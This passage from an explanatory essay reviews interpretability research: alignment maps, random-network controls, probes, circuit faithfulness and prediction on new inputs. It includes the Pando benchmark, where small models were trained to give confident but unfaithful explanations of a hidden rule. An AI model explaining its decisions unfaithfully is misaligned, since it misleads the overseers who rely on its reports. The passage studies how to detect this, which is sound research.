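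One of their algorithms for the equality task shows the difference. It copies the first object into a variable and then does everything else in a single step. No map got its IIA much above 50 per cent on new inputs. Even on its own training examples, the non-linear map didn't exceed 55 per cent when there were 1,280,000 of them, but it exceeded 99 per cent when there were only 1,000. The map was probably too small to memorise the larger set.

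The maps for the IOI task worked on sentences outside their training data. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the IIA was low. A map that had found the variable "ABAB or ABBA" shouldn't depend on which names appear, so the low IIA suggests that the maps had learned facts about particular names.

### Generalisation as a reply

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar worry about physical objects. They argued that on a loose enough definition of computation, ordinary objects perform almost any computation, because someone can always label an object's successive states as the steps of a program. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the object's parts must also affect one another in the way the program's parts do. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the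 new theorem as an even stronger argument of this kind. It also defeats Chalmers's reply if the map is unrestricted.

They illustrate this with a circuit for the equality task. One gate computes P, whether the first pair matches. Another gate, R, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies R. No gate computes Q, whether the second pair matches. But Q is true exactly when P and R agree, so a map can recover Q from those two gates. To change P while leaving Q alone, a researcher has to fix P's value and also rewire R so that it depends only on the second pair.

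Geiger, Harding and Icard say that this circuit implements the algorithm of comparing each pair and then comparing the results, because a researcher can change either variable separately and the output responds correctly. Many people would deny this, but Geiger, Harding and Icard think their real objection is that the algorithm is a poor explanation of the circuit.

On this account, a good explanation predicts what a system will do outside the cases already tested. This matters because researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, often want to know how it will respond to further training, and can rarely define a task completely. Suppose a child succeeds with pairs of shapes and faces. If she does so by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, which a contrived map would give no reason to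 expect.

This advice is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself. The map in the theorem works for every possible input, so some contrived maps generalise perfectly. A test on new inputs is informative only if the researcher first fitted the map to a limited sample. Suppose someone fits a map to eight of the twelve free answers in the XOR table and then checks the other four. A map that had only memorised the eight would get the other four right by luck one time in 16, so success would provide 4 bits of evidence.

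Testing on ordinary held-out data is not enough either, because the non-linear maps for random networks passed that test. The new inputs have to differ in a way that matters, as the new names did, and the researcher should say which differences matter before running the test. The test is also fair only if the network can handle the new inputs. If it can't, a correct explanation should predict its failure.

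Geiger, Harding and Icard also stress that Sutter and colleagues found the contrived maps hard to learn, even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object. For the other algorithms, the same kind of map fitted the trained networks almost perfectly and did well on random ones, so we can't rely on contrived maps being hard to find.

### Restricting the map

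The more obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, but these can miss information that a network stores in other ways. The restriction has some justification, because each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information stored linearly. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of the activations and its position in their magnitude, so a rotation, which is a linear map, cannot separate the positions.

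They know of no large pretrained language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. This evidence against linear maps is weaker than it seems, because a circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate.

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network uses, but if they allow flexible maps, they may find variables that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they recommend deciding case by case.

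### The dispute over probes

Researchers had the same argument about probes, which read information from a network's activations. Suppose a probe can tell from the activations whether a word is a noun. The network may have computed this, or the probe may have memorised which words are nouns. If every input produces different activations, a powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network computed it.

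Sutter and colleagues list several solutions that researchers proposed:

- Hewitt and Liang (2019) controlled for how much a probe can memorise, by testing it on control tasks as well.
- Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reported accuracy and complexity together, instead of choosing one level of complexity.
- Voita and Titov (2020) scored probes by description length, which charges for the effort of extracting a property as well as for errors.
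- Burns and colleagues (2023) trained probes without labels.

None of these settled the dispute. Many researchers moved on to interventions, which were supposed to show what a network uses, not just what its activations contain. But an alignment map both reads a variable from the activations and writes the changed value back, so a flexible map can do part of the task at either stage.

Description length is the most promising of these ideas for alignment maps, because it would give the free map in the XOR example no credit. Specifying the twelve free answers takes 12 bits, and the map accounts for twelve answers of 1 bit each, so the net gain is zero. A map that got all twelve right from a 5-bit rule would gain 7 bits. Counting the bits is harder for a real map, because a rotation in a large layer has many angles, and the number of bits needed to describe it depends on how precisely someone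 has to state them.

### Swaps that work through an idle path

Restricting maps to rotations doesn't rule out every misleading result, because a swap can also work by activating a dormant pathway. Sutter and colleagues credit this finding to Makelov and colleagues (2023). This problem is behind the dispute that Méloux and colleagues mentioned.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let x be 1 or −1, and suppose a network should output x. It has three units:

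- w equals x, and the network uses it.
- u also equals x, but the network ignores it.
- v is always 0 in normal runs, but would affect the output if it changed.

The output is w + 2v. A researcher who overlooks w claims that (u + v)/2 carries x, and tests the claim by swapping that quantity while keeping (u − v)/2 fixed:

| | Base | Source | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | −1 | 1 |
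| u | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| v | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Output, w + 2v | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The output changes to −1, as the claim predicts. The prediction holds for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100 per cent. Yet in normal runs the network computes its output from w alone. Swapping only u would have no effect, and neither would swapping only v, because v is always 0. Swapping the combination works because u carries information about the input and v can affect the output.

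Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop distributed alignment search, argued in a 2024 reply that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method. They also argued that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. In the example, changing v changes the output, so the swapped direction is a cause on one reasonable definition.

But the network does not normally store x there and use it. Researchers can test this by holding v at 0 during the swap. The output then stays at 1, which shows that the original swap worked by moving v to a value it never normally takes. In a real network, they would first have to find the idle direction, which could be difficult.

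### Running the analysis on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for how many would appear to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and recommends a randomised control as the equivalent check for neural networks.

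To run one, a researcher chooses a score for explanations, such as a probe's accuracy or an IIA, and applies the whole method to the trained network. The researcher then makes B control networks with the same design and random weights, and applies the whole method to each, including any training of probes or maps. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\ T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where T is the trained network's score and T_b is the score of control b. If 3 of 100 controls do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/(B + 1), the lowest possible value. That is about 0.048 for 20 controls and 0.0099 for 100, so at least 19 controls are necessary to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

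The flexible alignment maps fail this test, because when every random network reaches an IIA of 100 per cent, every control ties with the trained network and p is 1. The eight-layer map for the largest Pythia model scored about the same before and after training, so its score can't be evidence of anything the model learned. The rotation's score rose as the model learned the task, which makes it better evidence. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have been doing part of the task too.

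*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments, each with 100 controls. Two used BERT, an early language model from Google.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Controls | Layers that beat the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Random weights | None |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Random weights | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Random weights, except for the word embeddings | Final layers |

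In the film review experiment, the probe did far better than guessing on every layer, so a researcher who made only that comparison would have reported a clear success. BERT's layers may still add some information about sentiment, because the probe's advantage over the controls grew in the later layers, though it was not large enough to be significant.

Similarly, layers that fail the part-of-speech test may still contain information about part of speech. A probe can learn much of a word's part of speech from its embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the word before the first layer, and this information survives a pass through random layers. The control shows only that a trained layer makes part of speech no easier to read than a random layer does.

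In the experiment on places, the probe could explain about 45 per cent of the variation in location from the embeddings alone. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the final layers. Most of the "map of the world" that the probe found was therefore already in the embeddings. The model had learned this geography, because embeddings are also learned in training, but a researcher who credited it to the later layers would be mostly wrong.

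Other methods need the same check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a finding by Heap and colleagues (2025) that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produce features that look interpretable. One likely reason is that random layers still pass on a lot of information about the words in the text. So a feature with a clear label, such as "days of the week", may reflect the text rather than anything the network learned to compute.

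### Why passing is a low bar

The choice of control determines what passing the test shows. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block matters, and comparison with a partly trained network shows whether a result appeared early or late in training. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the probe beats chance. Several of these controls take little compute even for large models, since they do not require retraining the network and sometimes need no new forward pass.

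Testing more layers raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. With 12 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold, that chance is about 46 per cent. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.004 here. With 100 controls, p cannot be lower than 0.0099, so no result could pass the corrected threshold. The researcher would need at least 239 controls.

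Even with enough controls, finding that an explanation fits a trained network better than random ones shows only that the trained network has something the random ones lack. A false account of its algorithm could easily pass this test, because the wrong algorithm may resemble the right one more than it resembles random computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore calls this kind of correction a low bar.

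A harder control would be a network that solves the same task by a different, known algorithm. For XOR, a researcher could build two wide networks, one that computes "at least one, but not both" and another that computes "a without b, or b without a", and check that the method finds in each network only the algorithm that network uses. If both networks meet the theorem's assumptions, a method with an unrestricted map could find both algorithms in both networks, and would fail this test.

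## Do explanations that pass predict behaviour on new inputs?

Nobody can build a control network for every algorithm a large language model might be using. It is often easier to find an input on which two explanations disagree and see how the network responds. For example, "it computes OR" and "it computes XOR" both fit a two-bit black box on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so we have to test (1, 1) to find out which is right.

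Whether a failure on new inputs counts against an explanation depends on the standard of adequacy. It clearly does for someone who judges explanations by simulatability. But a circuit is usually a claim about one behaviour on a stated set of inputs, so its discoverer can reply that the claim never covered other inputs. A feature attribution covers a single input. A compact proof covers every input in its domain, which is feasible when the input is four numbers between 0 and 63 but not when it is English text. Lee and colleagues require explanations to predict behaviour in new conditions, but they say that detecting failures to generalise remains a significant challenge for current methods.

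The circuit researcher's reply is fair, but most people who study a circuit on a hundred sentences from one template hope to learn something about sentences they haven't tried. Researchers call inputs in-distribution if they resemble those the network was trained or analysed on, and out-of-distribution if they differ from them in some systematic way.

### Simplified networks that stop matching

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the networks could predict the right closing bracket. To understand an attention head, researchers often look only at the few directions along which its queries and keys vary most. Friedman and colleagues built a simplified network by discarding all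 the other directions, then compared its predictions with the original's.

A simplified version of the network that kept only four directions agreed almost perfectly with the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On unseen patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly always right. Anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

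A simplification can also err by doing better than the original model. In another simplification, the head attended only to its single best match. This version was faithful except on strings nested deeper than any in training, where it slightly exceeded the original's accuracy of about 75 per cent. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that they trained on Java functions and tested on other programming languages.

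*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests why this happens. The directions with the most variation may capture some features better than others. In one small network, keeping two directions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until the simplification kept at least four. If the easy feature is enough for the familiar inputs, testing on those inputs won't show that the hard one is missing.

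### Using a mechanism to check answers

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that explanations carry over to new inputs. The paper tests whether a mechanism found on ordinary inputs can be used to predict which of a model's answers to altered inputs are correct. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on five tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), judging whether a price lies between two bounds, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction.

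For each task they took an algorithm from earlier work and located its main variable with distributed alignment search. In IOI, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, then works like this:

1. Run the model on the new input, for example an IOI sentence with names from another language, and note its answer.
2. Copy the part of the internal state that carries the variable into runs on several ordinary sentences.
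3. Measure how reliably the model now picks the name in the position that the copied variable indicates.

The more reliably the variable works in its new surroundings, the more likely the method rates the original answer to be correct. The main rivals were the model's own confidence in its answer and a probe that Huang and colleagues trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, using activations at the end of the prompt. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Here are the results for one kind of change per task, with the best of several confidence measures:

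| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Prices, different currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Facts, different worked examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Instruction, reworded | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

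Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten input changes tested. On ordinary inputs, though, the probe did better on three of the five tasks, including prices, where it scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. A researcher who tested only on ordinary inputs would have chosen the probe for prices, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed.

In the experiment, variables with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally gave better predictions, but this relationship no longer held once IIA was close to 1. Some states in early layers had a very high IIA and still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidate states have similar IIAs, researchers should prefer the one that predicts better.

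Counterfactual simulation estimates whether to trust an answer the model has already given, rather than predicting the answer. That would be useful to someone checking automatically generated medical records, but it is easier than forward simulation. The method also requires an initial algorithm. Nobody has one that covers exam questions on both abstract algebra and international law, so for that task the researchers used only the multiple-choice format, and the advantage in the table is small.

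### Attention patterns that predict without causing

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to forecast outputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every network learned to classify such strings with at least 99 per cent accuracy.

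The researchers then tested strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but nests them incorrectly. Sixty-six of the networks accepted every such string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent. Another 18 classified them by the first bracket alone. Those 18 can't have been using that rule on the familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. So even a perfect account of how these networks classified the familiar strings could have missed the rule they used on the new ones.

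To forecast which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on familiar strings. In some networks, a head separates the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far from those where they don't. Among the networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. The researchers also tested forecasts for networks that had played no part in fitting the predictor, again with 0.5 as chance:

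| Predictor | Networks held out at random | Networks with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| A head that tracks bad nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings, such as the number of layers | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Forecasts based only on the training settings were the best, as long as the predictor had already seen other networks with the same settings. When it hadn't, their accuracy fell almost to chance, while forecasts based on attention kept some of their accuracy.

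Next, the researchers ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average. On the new strings, networks with heads that always favour the badly nested positions got worse at rejecting bad strings, while networks with heads that favour those positions only when the string also ends on one got better. The second type of head therefore seems to hinder networks from following the nesting rule, even though networks that have it tend to follow that rule.

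This result appears when the researchers sort the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sort them by behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour a forecaster could observe, ablating either type tends to reduce accuracy. A quarter of the heads that were of the second type on familiar strings changed their behaviour and consistently favoured badly nested positions on the new ones.

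A second task showed the same separation, though less strongly. The researchers used 79 transformers that turn statements into questions, such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A network that moved the first auxiliary verb would wrongly begin with "Doesn't". Heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted which networks would choose the correct verb, with a score of 0.76. But ablating those heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Other heads may have taken over, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit, so the result doesn't prove that the ablated heads normally do nothing.

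Li and colleagues conclude that causal faithfulness and predictive value are different goals, and they are willing to pursue prediction without causal faithfulness. Geneticists similarly use red hair to predict a person's response to painkillers, although the hair colour doesn't cause the response. By contrast, the early-layer states in Llama have the right causal effects but predict poorly.

Which goal matters depends on the use. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs its cause, because removing a sign of it could have no effect or make things worse. Someone who only wants to know where a network will fail can use a sign, as long as the sign and the failure keep occurring together. Li and colleagues learned that connection from hundreds of trained networks whose behaviour on new strings they could check, but nobody has hundreds of comparable frontier models. They acknowledge this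 limit, and call the reversed effect in the bracket task a proof of existence, not a general result.

### Choosing between circuits of the same size

A more basic question for circuit researchers is whether a high faithfulness score identifies the circuit that best reproduces the network's answers on new prompts of the same kind. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of including more of the network. They started from published circuits and replaced anywhere from one component to three-quarters of the components with others from outside the circuit.

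They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full network's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the network, always replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the second measure. These are the rates when one circuit in each pair is the published one:

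| Ablation used for the faithfulness score | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Mean | 33.9% | 1.7% |
| Zero | 3.9% | 55.6% |

For the greater-than circuit, the second measure is whether the predicted year is later than the starting year, not whether it matches the network's.

With 180 altered IOI circuits, the score ranked the worse circuit higher 61 times under mean ablation and 7 times under zero ablation. For the greater-than circuit, zero ablation produced more of these errors than mean ablation, so it is not safer in general. Even on IOI, the score under zero ablation misranked 19.5 per cent of pairs of altered circuits.

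The size of the errors matters as well as their number. Each circuit gave 300 answers on the second measure, because the researchers ran each of the 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations. In the misranked IOI pairs in the first row, the worse circuit lost an average of 0.33 percentage points, or one answer, so those pairs are practically ties. The average loss was 6.6 points, or about 20 answers, under mean ablation, and 26 points for the greater-than circuit under zero ablation.

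Geng and colleagues found the same problem among circuits from four automatic search methods. They compared pairs of circuits from the same method on four tasks in pretrained language models. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness, even when both measures used activations from other prompts. A better search method wouldn't fix this, because choosing circuits by faithfulness would still mean rejecting some of the better ones it found.

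Their explanation is that ablation gives the remaining components artificial inputs, which disrupt some circuits more than others. To test this, they restored some of the missing activations from the network's normal run for 100 misranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96. They tried up to 50 random selections of activations per pair, so some corrections could be luck, but each correction also had to work on the separate test prompts.

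The second measure also relies on ablation, which gives the first row of the table a built-in advantage. Geng and colleagues also point out that a circuit can match the network's answers without using its mechanism. They do establish, however, that a researcher can't treat a faithfulness score as a measure of performance on new prompts, even when the prompts come from the same template.

### Models with a hidden rule

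Sometimes a researcher could learn as much by asking the model as by looking inside it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a benchmark to separate these two sources of information. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, by following a hidden rule. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of these facts. Some copies learned to explain their decisions correctly, some learned no explanations, and some learned to give a confident explanation based entirely on the wrong facts.

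A stronger language model then saw ten of a copy's decisions, plus the output of at most one interpretability method, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. Another language model applied that rule to 90 more cases. The table shows the percentage of the copy's decisions that it predicted correctly:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
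|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were faithful. When they were missing or unfaithful, the most useful method was relevance patching, which uses gradients to score each fact's influence on the decision. Autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit over the ten decisions alone. Unfaithful explanations seem to have been slightly worse than none, as Jacovi and Goldberg feared for their judge, but the two-point difference is within the margin of error.

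Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal method can add:

$$\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

Here Acc* is the best possible accuracy given the information in brackets. D is the ten decisions, V is the model's own explanation, W is the method's output, X is the new case and Y is the model's decision on it. I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If the model's explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and the method can't improve the prediction, however accurately it describes the network.

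Most methods probably failed because they detected facts the model represents, whether or not it uses them. Zhong and colleagues examined the scores several methods gave to each fact about the cars. Whether the fact was in the hidden rule explained an extra 56 per cent of the variation in scores for relevance patching and 19 per cent for gradients, but at most about 2 per cent for the other methods they analysed.

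Relevance patching was better at finding the right facts than the accuracy figures suggest. The F1 score for naming them rose from 0.62 without explanations to 0.78 with relevance patching. Predicting a decision also requires the cut-off values, such as how old a car may be, and these are hard to infer from ten examples. For rules with four facts, every method scored between 57 and 61 per cent. The copies are small and their rules are simple by design, so these results don't show how the methods would rank on a large model with a naturally learned behaviour. Still, the results are discouraging for methods that struggled in such an easy setting.

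### Good forecasts without an explanation

A black-box predictor can forecast a network's behaviour well without explaining it. An exact copy of the network, for example, would forecast perfectly. In the bracket experiment, the training settings gave the best forecasts for ordinary held-out networks, but a setting such as the number of layers doesn't explain how a network judges a string. The five general attention statistics, none of which involves nesting, did slightly better than the head that tracks bad nesting. In *Pando*, a simple program used the fact that the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. It reached 78.5 per cent on the copies with false explanations, compared with 78.7 for relevance patching.

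So successful prediction can't be enough to make an explanation adequate. Li and colleagues argue, in effect, that prediction is a worthwhile goal by itself, which is reasonable for someone who wants a warning system. But prediction alone leaves unanswered the questions that a circuit or an algorithm was supposed to answer, such as which part of the network to change.

A better response is to ask how much the explanation improves on the best forecast available without it. This repeats Hase and Bansal's comparison with a stronger baseline than an unaided reader. The comparison is most informative when conditions change, because a black-box predictor has learned only the correlations in earlier data. Predictions from training settings fell from 0.95 to 0.54 on unfamiliar networks, and the probe for prices lost about a third of its score with a new currency format. An explanation that still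 predicts well under such changes deserves some credit. It would deserve more if it also predicted the results of interventions, which an ordinary black-box predictor cannot do.

### Committing to predictions in advance

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a 2026 competition that would test prediction on much more capable models. Entrants would get a mathematical olympiad problem, a model that solved it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They would then predict whether the model will solve most of the altered versions correctly. The organisers plan to use at least eight leading models and 30 unpublished test problems, which entrants' programs could access only on the organisers' servers.

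Early baselines leave plenty of room for improvement. On a sample with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on its activations was right about 58 per cent of the time and a classifier based on its uncertainty about 69 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Both figures have wide margins of error. Keeping the problems hidden should make it hard to tune a method to the answers. The competition would test whether a model's internals contain useful warning signs, but a classifier that explains nothing could win, so winning would not show that anyone's explanation of the model is right.

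To test an explanation, researchers would have to publish it and its predictions before running the model on the new inputs. Someone other than the author should derive the predictions, because an author can always find a reading that fits. The inputs should be ones for which rival explanations predict different behaviour, and they should include cases where the explanation being tested implies that the model will fail. A black-box predictor with access to the same earlier data should also predict the model's behaviour on these inputs.

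A few dozen inputs can be enough to show that an explanation predicts better than a black-box predictor. Suppose the explanation gives each of its predictions a 90 per cent chance and is right 90 per cent of the time, while the black-box predictor gives the same outcomes a 70 per cent chance. Each correct prediction then favours the explanation by log₂(0.9/0.7), or 0.36 bits, and each wrong one counts against it by log₂(0.3/0.1), or 1.58 bits. The average gain is about 0.17 bits per input, so 60 independent inputs would provide about 10 bits, or odds of roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour of the explanation. Sixty sentences from one template would not be independent, because one lucky guess about the template could make all the predictions correct.
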